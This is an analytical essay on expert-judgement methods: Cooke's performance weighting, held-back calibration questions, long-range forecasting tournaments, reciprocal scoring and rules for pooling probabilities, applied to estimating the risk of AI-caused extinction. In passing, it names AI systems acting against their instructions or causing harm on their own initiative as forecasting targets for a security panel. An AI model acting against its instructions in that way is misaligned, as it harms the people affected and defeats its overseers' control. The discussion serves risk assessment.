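Scoring a method on the same questions used to set its weights makes it look more accurate than it is. Since the quantities of interest rarely become known in time, Colson and Cooke held back some of the calibration questions. They set the weights on 80% of the questions, scored the result on the rest, and averaged over every possible split. For a study with ten questions, there are 45 ways to hold back two. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand if the two methods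 were equally good. Its typical advantage was a factor of about 1.4, down from 3.4 when the same questions were used for both weighting and scoring.

Performance weighting also lost statistical accuracy on the held-back questions, reaching only about three-quarters of equal weighting's level. It scored higher overall because it was twice as informative. Cooke and colleagues found the same pattern when they extended the data to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Performance weighting scored higher overall in 42 of the studies, but its average statistical accuracy was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting.

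Doubling the information roughly halves the width of a 90% range. An engineer deciding how thick to make a wall may accept slightly less reliable ranges to get narrower ones. This trade-off is less attractive for extinction risk, because a falsely narrow range could lead a government to rule out the worst case.

Cooke updated the comparison to 58 studies. Performance weighting had the higher combined score in 53 of them, measured on the same questions that set the weights. But some panels are inaccurate under any weighting. One of the 58 studies asked five experts about antibiotic resistance in Spain, and their combined distribution had a statistical accuracy of about 0.00001 with equal weights and 0.00004 with performance weights. The calibration questions can at least reveal when a whole profession is wrong in the same way, which an ordinary survey can't.

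### The dispute over held-back questions

In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen became the first to ask whether performance weighting would still win on questions not used to set the weights. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and tested the combination on the missing question. Performance weighting won in nine of the 14 studies he examined, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Lin and Cheng applied the same approach to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weighting, but they found none when they later applied it to 40 studies.

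Cooke's main reply is that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) gives the example of a coin that has come up heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. They have done equally well, so they get equal weights, and their combined forecast gives tails a 50% chance.

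If the analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the combination gives tails a probability of only 32%. The analyst then tests it on the removed tail. Removing a head likewise makes the combination underestimate heads. Over ten tosses, the probability it gives to the actual results falls to about 1% of what it should be. In general, removing a question raises the weight of whoever answered it badly.

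Cooke also found large differences between Lin and Cheng's scores and those in the original studies, which suggests an error in one of the programs. His coin example is extreme, but he is right about the direction of the bias. Clemen's result is therefore weak evidence against the model.

The newer tests have their own weakness, which favours the model. Two questions provide very little evidence about statistical accuracy. Colson and Cooke acknowledge the loss but argue that it affects both methods equally. The scores of the invented experts suggest otherwise. Over all ten questions, A's statistical accuracy is about 460 times B's. If the analyst scores them on two questions at a time and averages over the 45 possible pairs, A gets about 0.50 and B about 0.20. Multiplying by information leaves A at 0.50 and raises B to 0.41. B is still badly overconfident, but the short test barely penalises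 him for it, so his narrow ranges bring his score close to A's.

Performance weighting normally gives narrower ranges than equal weighting, so tests with few questions should make it look better than it is. When Colson and Cooke held back half of the questions for testing instead of a fifth, it outperformed equal weighting in 22 of the 33 studies, down from 26. But weights based on half the questions are also less reliable, which could explain the drop equally well. In 2013 Cooke had recommended keeping at least eight questions for the test, which leaves at most two to set the weights in a study with ten.

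### Judging the model by its own score

Cooke's weights rest on the definition of a good expert in *Experts in Uncertainty*, and most of the validation work uses that same definition to decide which combination is better. Even a perfect split of the questions would not remove this objection. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises it about the first 45 studies, in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights 44 times. Multiplying statistical accuracy by information is one reasonable way to trade them off, but someone who cared more about accuracy would choose another formula and might find that equal weighting does better.

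Forecasting tournaments score each forecast separately against its outcome and add up the results. Cooke rejects this method because it can favor an expert whose probabilities don't match the observed frequencies. In his example, two weather forecasters each give ten different probabilities of rain, from 5% to 95%, using each one on 100 of 1,000 days. When Expert 1 says 5%, it rains on 5% of days, when she says 15%, it rains on 15%, and so on. When Expert 2 gives a probability below 50%, it never rains, and when she gives one above 50%, it always does. A common rule that scores each day separately gives Expert 2 the better average, 0.835 compared with 0.665 for Expert 1, but Cooke thinks it would be a mistake to rely on Expert 2.

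The example is less convincing than Cooke thinks. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would never get wet or carry it needlessly if they followed Expert 2, but would often do both if they followed Expert 1. Expert 2's probabilities are wrong, but she knows far more about the weather. Cooke's objection is stronger when a decision depends on the size of a probability, as it does for extinction. A government might accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 and refuse one of 1 in 100, so it needs well-calibrated probabilities.

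A more direct answer to the charge is to test the model on something its score doesn't reward, such as how close an expert's median is to the truth. Cooke and colleagues did this by comparing the performance-weighted combination with a plain average of the experts' medians, which is roughly what people do when they average best guesses. The plain average's errors were typically 1.65 times as large.

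But the 1.65 figure reflects both the weights and the way the experts' answers were elicited and combined. The benchmark's errors were also 1.46 times as large as those of the equal-weight combination, which averages the experts' whole distributions and then takes the median. Dividing 1.65 by 1.46 gives a factor of only about 1.13 for the weights, so most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining them properly.

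For example, the organisers asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

The comparison seems to reuse the questions that set the weights, so even 1.13 may overstate the model's advantage. Colson and Cooke cite an earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues that avoids this problem by using held-back questions. On those questions, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median 74% of the time. This is the best evidence that the model's success isn't just a result of the score it uses.

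### What ten questions can reveal

Another objection to the weights is that ten questions are too few to establish whether an expert is well calibrated. Bolger and Rowe (2015) made this argument in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, according to Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Weights based on ten questions are therefore uncertain themselves, a problem that equal weighting avoids.

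In a reply also called *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Cooke objects that their evaluation didn't use the large public record of expert performance. That record doesn't refute their arithmetic, though, and Cooke's own simulations partly support it. Cooke compares a perfectly calibrated expert with one whose 90% ranges contain the true value 80% of the time and another whose ranges contain it only 60% of the time. Even 50 questions can't reliably distinguish the perfectly calibrated expert from the one at 80%. On ten questions, the expert at 60% has a 46% chance of scoring above 0.05 and a 14% chance of outscoring the perfectly calibrated expert.

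The worked example has the same weakness. A got the highest possible score even though her ranges contained eight of the ten true values, as one would expect if her 90% ranges were really 80% ranges. If two of B's six misses, one from each end, had fallen inside his ranges, his statistical accuracy would have risen from 0.002 to 0.10, and A's share of the weight would have dropped from over 99% to about 80%.

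Cooke's defence is that the model only needs to find large differences between experts, and that real panels have them. In Colson and Cooke's studies, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Ten questions are usually enough to spot somebody like B, but too few to justify giving one good expert 60% of the weight and another 40%, although the formula will produce weights that exact.

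Ten questions may also contain less evidence than they appear to. The p-value assumes that the questions are independent, but Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, points out that their answers often share a cause. In a study of political violence, eight of the 21 calibration questions were about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different part of the world. A worldwide surge would have pushed all eight answers above the experts' ranges, and the score would have counted one surprise as eight errors. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones, though the figure depends on assumptions about how the questions are related.

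The usual assumption that calibration questions are independent could make experts look worse than they are. Calleo rescored 453 experts from 45 published studies. Under that assumption, 75% of them had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. If each study's questions counted as only half as many independent ones, the share would fall to 53%. Experts would still look overconfident on the whole, but less so, and the expert with the most weight would change in about 9% of the studies. An AI panel would have the same problem if all its calibration questions concerned one year's progress, since a single breakthrough could affect every answer.

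### Lasting differences or luck

If scores on ten questions were mostly luck, the weights would be useless. Cooke and colleagues tested this possibility, which they call the random expert hypothesis. For each question, they shuffled the answers at random among the panel's members, so that each scrambled "expert" had a mixture of different people's answers. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies and compared the scrambled panels' scores with those of the real panel.

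If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average statistical accuracy would land in the top 5% of the scrambled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The team estimated that the experts might be interchangeable in about a fifth of the panels, and concluded that in most panels some people really are better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

That conclusion seems right, but they also argue that anybody who thinks equal weighting is at least as good as performance weighting must believe that experts differ only by luck, so the scrambling test refutes equal weighting too. This doesn't follow, because experts may differ in skill while ten questions measure the differences too roughly for the weights to help. The test also can't separate skill from a bad day. An expert who had slept badly might do worse on all ten questions, which would look like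 a lasting trait.

### Newer comparisons

Several recent comparisons use measures other than Cooke's score, and their support for his method is mixed. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts, set the weights on 20 questions and tested the combined estimates on 40 new ones. The test used a standard score for quantiles, on which lower is better. When every expert kept some weight, performance weighting scored 13% to 19% lower than equal weighting. With the optimised cut-off, which gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts, performance weighting did little or no better than equal weighting. The simulated experts were programmed to keep the same habits on new questions, which real experts may not do. Still, the result suggests that the cut-off, which is the hardest part of the method to defend in public, may also contribute least to accuracy.

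*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) also found that no single expert came close to the equal-weight combination on a logarithmic score across 11 calibration questions. The comparison did not include performance weights, but it shows that an analyst may lose accuracy by relying on one expert.

Williams and colleagues compared the classical model with equal weighting and the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), using experts who were helping to plan a trial of a test for motor neurone disease. In SHELF, experts give private judgements, discuss them, and then agree on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing them all. All three methods did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. However, the study used only one panel, and SHELF may have done well partly because its experts reconsider each question, which helped the students in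 RAND's experiments even without discussion.

Computer scientists have begun to apply Cooke's model to panels of language models. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), Cooke's weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they did not score best on every measure. The weights helped most when some of the language models were unreliable, because the calibration questions identified them. Plain averaging was competitive when all the language models were good.

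A panel on AI catastrophe could well include some experts with good reasons for their confidence and others without, and nobody can tell them apart by job title. Weighting them by even a rough test of accuracy should keep the most overconfident from dominating the result.

The test takes work. Cooke and colleagues recommend interviews or supervised meetings. They discourage the method the AI Impacts survey used, which was to send questionnaires to large numbers of experts in the hope that enough would reply. They say the hardest part is finding analysts who understand the statistics well enough to explain them to the experts and to whoever commissioned the study.

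The organisers of an AI panel can test whether performance weighting is better before adopting it. Colson and Cooke suggest checking each study on held-back questions and considering equal weights if performance weighting does better only on the questions used to set the weights. With ten questions that check will be weak, so it would be sensible to ask twenty or more on unrelated subjects, let every expert keep some weight, and publish both the performance-weighted and equal-weight results. The choice of weights hardly matters if the two results for a link are 2% and 3%, but if they are 0.1% and 10%, readers need to know which experts account for the gap and how they did on the test.

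## Whether accuracy on checkable questions carries over to extinction

Under Cooke's model, an epidemiologist who estimates the size of past outbreaks well gets more influence over the panel's answer on whether a pandemic could kill everyone. The main objection to this has three premises:

1. Experts earn their weights on questions that resolve.
2. Extinction never resolves for anyone able to score it.
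3. Skill at questions that resolve may differ from skill at judging extinction.

If all three are true, the weights may measure the wrong skill. The first two are hard to dispute, so whether the argument holds depends mainly on the third.

Beard and colleagues argue that nobody can calibrate experts on existential risks because such events are unprecedented. They consider testing people on nearer events instead. For example, those who correctly predicted AI's short-term milestones could be given more say about its long-term future. But they see no obvious way to find out how success at one relates to success at the other. The two could still be closely related.

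If accuracy on checkable questions is unrelated to accuracy on extinction, weighting experts by performance is no better than weighting them at random. Random weights do some harm, because they can concentrate on one or two people and lose the benefit of averaging. Equal weights avoid this. But a plain survey of AI researchers also relies on untested judgement about extinction, so the lack of a relationship would be no reason to trust the survey's median.

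### Ranges, yes-or-no events and small probabilities

Cooke's model scores the ranges experts give for measurable quantities, such as the money lost to cybercrime. Extinction either happens or it doesn't, so experts give it a probability, not a range that the model can score. The organisers could express some steps leading to extinction as quantities, but extinction would still lie far out in the tail of each expert's distribution, where there are few true values to test accuracy. With ten questions, an average of only 0.5 true values would fall above a well-calibrated expert's 95% quantiles. Cooke accepts that the tails in expert judgement are poorly constrained, so he wanted an information score that was insensitive to them.

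Suppose a panellist on link 4 estimates how many people an engineered virus will kill after the first 100,000. Her median is 1 million and her 95% quantile is 50 million. Two standard curves that fit both numbers are the lognormal, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the power law, on which each tenfold rise in the death toll cuts the probability by the same factor.

| Chance of more than | Lognormal | Power law |
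|---|---|---|
| 50 million deaths | 5% | 5% |
| 800 million deaths | 0.25% | 1% |
| 8 billion deaths | 0.008% | 0.25% |

The two curves differ by a factor of four for an event that kills a tenth of humanity and by a factor of about thirty for one that kills nearly everyone. Even if the expert did perfectly on her calibration questions, that might not be a reason to prefer one curve to the other.

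An analyst could instead score yes-or-no forecasts directly, by collecting all the events to which an expert gave a 1% probability and counting how many happened. This takes many forecasts when the probabilities are small. An event with probability p on each of n independent occasions has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never happening. If p is 1%, that chance first falls below 5% when n is 299, so the analyst would need at least 299 non-events in a row to reject 1% as too high at the 5% level. At one trial a year, rejecting a rate of 0.1% in the same way would take about 3,000 years.

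Comparing two experts isn't much easier. If one gives 1% to each of 100 independent events, the other gives 0.1%, and none of them happens, the odds favour the second expert by only about 2.5 to 1. A single occurrence would count ten to one in favour of the first.

A single question can test how well experts judge a small rate if the true rate is measured over thousands of cases. The salmonella question from Cooke and colleagues is a good model because the true rate was just 1.8%. Each expert gave an ordinary range, and the analyst learned something about how well they judge small probabilities.

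No number of such questions can rule out a mistake in the argument behind an estimate. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes the point that a risk assessment gives the probability of a hazard only on the condition that its main argument is correct. Suppose a demographer puts link 5 at 1 in a million, because she thinks people on remote islands would survive anything that killed the rest. If there is a 1% chance that her argument is wrong, and the probability would then be 1 in 100, the total is

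0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000, a hundred times her figure. *Probing the Improbable* recommends a "red" team of devil's advocates who try to demonstrate the risk. It also recommends checking whether the theory behind an estimate gives the right frequency for smaller, commoner disasters.

### Calibration questions for each link

Most of the experts in a link-by-link design don't need to be good at judging extinction, which is the best reply to the transfer objection. The epidemiologist on link 4 needs to be right about how diseases spread, and that can be checked against real outbreaks. Experts would answer each of the illustrative questions below with 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

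| Field | Links | Sample calibration questions |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 1 | Of 200 newly written software tasks, each of which took a professional at least a day, how many will a named AI system finish? How many months will pass before a freely downloadable system matches that score? |
| Security | 2 | Of 5,000 hospital employees who receive a simulated phishing email, how many will enter their passwords? How many software flaws will the US cybersecurity agency add to its list of exploited vulnerabilities next quarter? |
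| Epidemiology | 3 and 4 | In the next ten outbreaks that the World Health Organization announces, what will be the median number of days between the first known case and the announcement? Of 2,000 traced contacts of measles patients in a past outbreak, how many fell ill? |
| Political science | 3 | Of 50 industrial accidents that each killed at least 100 people, how many led to a new national safety law within two years? How many countries will file their next annual report under the International Health Regulations by the deadline? |

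Some checkable questions are about records that the analyst holds and the expert hasn't seen. Others are about the next few months, so nobody can look up the answers, but the organisers have to wait for them before calculating the experts' weights.

Including near misses would provide more events to count. Beard and colleagues describe a proposal by the risk modeller Gordon Woo to include them when estimating the frequency of rare disasters. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of striking the Earth each year, there is about a two in three chance that a century of records will contain no strike, and anyone who relies on strikes alone will then underestimate the danger. Counting the asteroids that passed close by gives a better estimate. For link 2, the security panel could forecast how many times AI companies will report that a system acted against its instructions but was stopped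 before it did harm. That number would also depend on how hard the companies look for such incidents and how much they disclose.

Checkable questions are plentiful for link 1 but run out towards the end of the chain. Link 2 has good questions about human attackers and their targets, but none about AI systems that kill a thousand people on their own initiative, because that has never happened. For link 3, experts can study how governments dealt with epidemics and accidents, though neither involves an opponent that plans ahead. For link 4, the only episode that may have killed a tenth of humanity within a few years is the Black Death, and one medieval case with poor records can't be used to score anyone. Link 5 has no direct questions. Conservation biologists could answer questions about island populations and animal species that dwindled to a few hundred, but this would test their understanding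 of small populations, not their ability to judge how likely humanity is to be reduced to a small population.

All the links after the first are also conditional on very capable AI existing, but the calibration questions come from a world without it. Someone who understands the epidemics of the past thirty years may still misjudge one in which both the attackers and the vaccine makers have help from such AI.

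The objection is therefore weakest for link 1 and strongest for link 5. Fortunately, the worried and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration disagreed most about the middle links, where experts can be at least partly tested.

### The ice-sheet panels

The closest precedent is a series of panels on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level by 2100. In *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise from the ice sheets*, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) asked glaciologists the same eleven questions in 2010 and again in 2012. They also asked about the recent behaviour of the ice sheets, which has been measured. Cooke's records for the 2012 panel list ten experts and eleven calibration questions.

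The panel's median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was 29 cm, and its 95th percentile was 84 cm. The experts were very uncertain whether recent ice loss was a lasting trend or natural variation.

Bamber and Aspinall repeated their survey, which let them check the experts' judgements without knowing the outcome. According to Beard and colleagues, the experts had to answer without referring to their first answers. An expert whose estimate swings widely with no new evidence is probably guessing, though Beard and colleagues point out that a change may also mean she has learned something. In 2012, Bamber and Aspinall asked participants whether they thought their own judgements had changed significantly, which helps a little to distinguish guessing from learning. An AI panel should repeat its questions too, but it shouldn't give experts extra weight for consistency,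 because a researcher who has announced the same p(doom) for ten years would score perfectly whether or not it was accurate.

A second study followed in 2018, with twenty experts and sixteen calibration questions in Cooke's records. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* reprints one of its main questions. It assumes that the world has warmed by 5°C by 2100 and asks how many millimetres Greenland will have added to sea level through each of three processes: the build-up of snow, the run-off of meltwater and the discharge of ice into the sea. The experts answered similar questions about West and East Antarctica. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, reported these totals for 2100:

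| Warming by 2100 | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Bamber and colleagues also published the experts' responses and the preparatory materials, so outsiders can check the calculation.

Performance weighting improved statistical accuracy much more for the second panel than for the first. In 2012, the combined distribution scored 0.49 with equal weights and 0.62 with performance weights. In 2018, it scored 0.13 and 0.94. Cooke calculated these scores on the same questions used to set the weights, so they overstate the advantage of performance weighting. Even so, a score of 0.94 means that some combination of glaciologists matched the recent record very well.

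No one yet knows whether the same experts are right about 2100, but there is a fairly strong case that accuracy on the calibration questions carries over, because the main questions concern the same ice sheets and the same physics. However, the ice may behave differently in a much warmer world. The first link in an AI panel's chain is similar, because the panel can be tested on today's systems and then asked about future ones, but the last link, extinction, has no comparable test.

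The ice-sheet panels also show that research can make experts less certain. Measurements and models had improved a great deal by 2018, but Bamber and colleagues found that the experts' uncertainty had grown since the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), mostly because of doubts about how the ice would flow. An AI panel's ranges could likewise widen from one year to the next without the panel having failed. Even when a panel uses calibration questions, researchers can still disagree about how to combine the experts' answers. Two other researchers combined the first panel's answers differently and got a considerably lower upper estimate, and Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*.

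### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

Researchers can test the third premise directly by checking whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. According to a review for Open Philanthropy, a proper experiment would take at least ten years to give each result. In the meantime, people argue about whether long-range forecasting works by citing a few predictions that look prescient or a few that failed badly.

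In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and non-specialists which countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change. The last of these forecasts resolved in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scores them with the Brier score, which for each forecast is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

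| Topic | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists were clearly better on nuclear weapons, but on borders the difference was no larger than chance would produce. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors about borders also grew 2.5 times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell faster on the topic where expertise gave no advantage in short-range forecasts. This suggests that knowledge that helps with near-term questions in a field can keep helping for decades, but whether it does varies by field, which is a good reason to test each link's experts separately.

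The evidence is thin, since it covers two topics and only 15 nuclear specialists. Forecasters had to answer in multiples of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero, so the study can't show whether anyone could distinguish 1% from 4%. The results also depended on a few events. The specialists' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, but disappeared when they rescored them as if a nuclear war had occurred.

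Organisers can check whether a panellist's long-range forecasts are consistent without waiting for any outcome. Tetlock and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how fast risks add up. A constant 1% annual risk comes to 63% over a century. If a panellist thinks AI poses a constant 0.1% annual risk of extinction, her figure for the period to 2100 should be about 7%. If she writes 1%, she needs to revise one of the two numbers.

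### The tournament's first 38 results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a more direct test, because its participants forecast both near-term events and extinction. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 questions (of 172) that had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, small enough to be chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

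Experts did better on AI. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
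| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so by more. Each of the four results was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect rapid progress in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

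Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress rapidly. If so, AI researchers' success on questions about AI is weaker evidence of insight than it looks.

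The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the various long-term risks, including extinction, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither the worried nor the unworried participants therefore had a clearly better record, and weighting participants by their accuracy on these questions would probably have changed the tournament's extinction estimates very little.

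This result is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems. Many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Most sensible people score about the same on such questions, so we can't learn much from the scores about how forecasting skill relates to anything else. The AI questions also bore only on link 1, whereas most of the disagreement about extinction remained even when both groups assumed the technology would arrive. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

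### Scoring forecasters against each other

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose rewarding good forecasts without waiting for the outcome, by testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgements. The tournament used the main version of this idea, reciprocal scoring, for its long-range questions.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into two groups, and pay each person according to how close her forecast comes to the other group's median. If she expects the others to research the question carefully and answer honestly, her best guess about their median is also her best guess about the truth.

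In June 2021, researchers randomly assigned about 1,280 people to three groups and asked them to forecast figures for the end of that month, such as temperatures, oil prices and Covid cases. One group competed for prizes for matching the real outcomes, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third knew that nobody would score them. The first two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, and both beat the third's. When the researchers scored the full ranges people gave, the group rewarded for matching real outcomes did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching the panel.

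This shows that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder. But the superforecasters were a good target because they were the most accurate group on those questions. Nobody knows whether any panel is accurate about extinction, so the doubt about transfer also applies to the panel that everyone is trying to match.

The supporting theory assumes that each forecaster's information is unbiased, so that individual errors cancel out. Suppose the true probability of extinction is 5%, but everyone has read the same literature, which omits one path to extinction and implies a probability of 1%. They all predict 1%, match each other and win the prize. A bigger prize would make them read the same literature more carefully, but it wouldn't correct the error they share.

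Now suppose one forecaster discovers the missing path and comes to believe 5%. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, she cares about being right as well as about the prize. If the prize matters four times as much to her, her best answer is

(1 × 5% + 4 × 1%) / 5 = 1.8%.

The scoring has pushed her most of the way back to the shared error.

Karger and colleagues recognise this danger, and their remedy for private information is large teams whose members share what they find. If each of fifty people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, so a forecaster who finds it can safely use it. That should work for a fact that convinces anyone who sees it, but it won't help with an argument that the other team has heard and rejected, which is the usual situation in disputes about AI.

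They also worry that forecasters will be lazy. If three forecasters are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and all three answer zero without doing any research, their answers match and they all win. In the paper's model, one forecaster whom the others know to be diligent is enough to prevent this, because the others then have to match her answer.

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the tournament's participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risks. Among superforecasters, the best fifth at this task had a median of 0.088% for extinction by AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. They may have been better forecasters, but people often assume that others think as they do, which gives those with typical opinions an advantage at this task. If that explains their scores, weighting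 a panel by these "reciprocal scores" would give the most influence to the members closest to the majority.

Reciprocal scoring is therefore better for rewarding effort than for deciding whose judgement counts. The organisers of an AI panel could ask each panellist for her own probability on link 5 and her prediction of the other panellists' median, and base the prize only on the prediction. A demographer who gives 5% as her own probability but predicts a median of 1% should then explain what she thinks the others have missed.

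## Combining experts and links into one probability

A pooling rule is a formula that turns several experts' probabilities into one. The choice of rule matters a lot when the experts disagree widely. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group's final median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Common rules combine those two numbers into a probability between 1.5% and 10%. If the organisers have split the outcome into links, they must also decide whether to pool the experts' answers for each link or pool each expert's overall probability.

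### Four ways to average 20% and 0.12%

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts, which is 10.06%. The median is the middle answer, or the halfway point between the two middle ones, so with two answers it is also 10.06%. The geometric mean is a root of the product of the probabilities. With two probabilities it is the square root, so the result is √(0.2 × 0.0012) ≈ 1.5%.

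When probabilities are combined by geometric mean, the chances of catastrophe and of avoiding it may not add up to 100%. The same two groups put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 80% and 99.88%, which have a geometric mean of 89.4%. Adding the 1.5% mean for catastrophe gives only 90.9%. Dividing both means by 0.909 restores the total to 100% and raises the chance of catastrophe to 1.7%.

An analyst can reach the same 1.7% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% becomes 0.25 and 0.12% becomes about 0.0012. Their geometric mean is 0.0173, which converts back to 1.7%. The geometric mean of the probabilities is close to that here, but the two methods can give very different results. Colson and Cooke give the example of one expert at 1% and another at 99%. The geometric mean of their probabilities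 is about 10%, and it would also be about 10% for the event not happening. The geometric mean of their odds is 1, which converts to 50%.

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the higher number. If the sceptics cut their estimate a hundredfold, to 0.0012%, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%. If even one expert answers zero, both geometric means become zero.

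### What each rule preserves

A sensible rule would seem to need at least the three properties in this table, but none of the four rules has them all.

| Rule | Result | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Same answer if new evidence arrives before or after pooling | Same answer if the analyst first splits the event into kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.1% | Yes | No | Yes |
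| Median | 10.1% | Yes | Only with an odd number of experts | No |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 1.5% | No | No | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | Yes | Yes | No |

When experts' probabilities are combined by arithmetic mean, the result depends on whether evidence arrives before or after they are combined. Suppose everyone learns something that is ten times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe. By Bayes' theorem, the worried group goes from 20% to 71% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 1.2%. The arithmetic mean of the new figures is 36%, but updating the old mean of 10.06% gives 53%. The geometric mean of odds gives 15% either way. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call this property external Bayesianity. They warn that without it, somebody could influence the result by choosing when to disclose evidence.

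The arithmetic mean gives two answers because the analyst kept weighting the groups equally after the new evidence. The worried group had more reason to expect that evidence, so its weight should rise from 50% to about 73%. The mean of the updated figures is then also 53%.

The geometric mean of odds gives inconsistent results when the analyst splits an event into kinds. Suppose one expert gives 10% to extinction through misuse of AI and 10% to extinction through loss of control, while another gives 0.1% and 10%. Pooling their totals of 20% and 10.1% gives 14.4%. If the analyst instead treats the two kinds of extinction and survival as three outcomes, takes the geometric mean for each and rescales them to add up to 100%, the probability of extinction is 11.5%. The arithmetic mean is about 15% either way.

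*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* cites a proof that no formula can have both the evidence property and the splitting property unless it adopts one expert's view. Some statisticians reply that a pooled probability isn't any one person's belief, so it needn't behave like one. That is a fair defence of using the pooled number to summarise opinion, but it doesn't help a minister who wants to treat the number as a probability and update it next year.

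### Shared and private evidence

When experts agree, all four rules return the number they agree on, and this can be a mistake. Suppose two experts both start at 1%. Each then finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises her estimate to 10%, multiplying her odds by about 11. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the starting odds by 11 twice and reach 55%, but all four rules would return 10%.

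The rule that produces 55% is called multiplicative pooling by Dietrich and List, who recommend it for experts whose evidence is private. They think geometric pooling suits experts who have the same evidence but interpret it differently. Panellists who have been through Delphi or IDEA share most of their reasons, so averaging is safer for them. As a compromise, forecasters sometimes take the geometric mean of the odds and make it more extreme. *Aggregating forecasts* describes an estimator that does this with a factor fitted to past forecasts, but nobody can fit that factor to extinctions.

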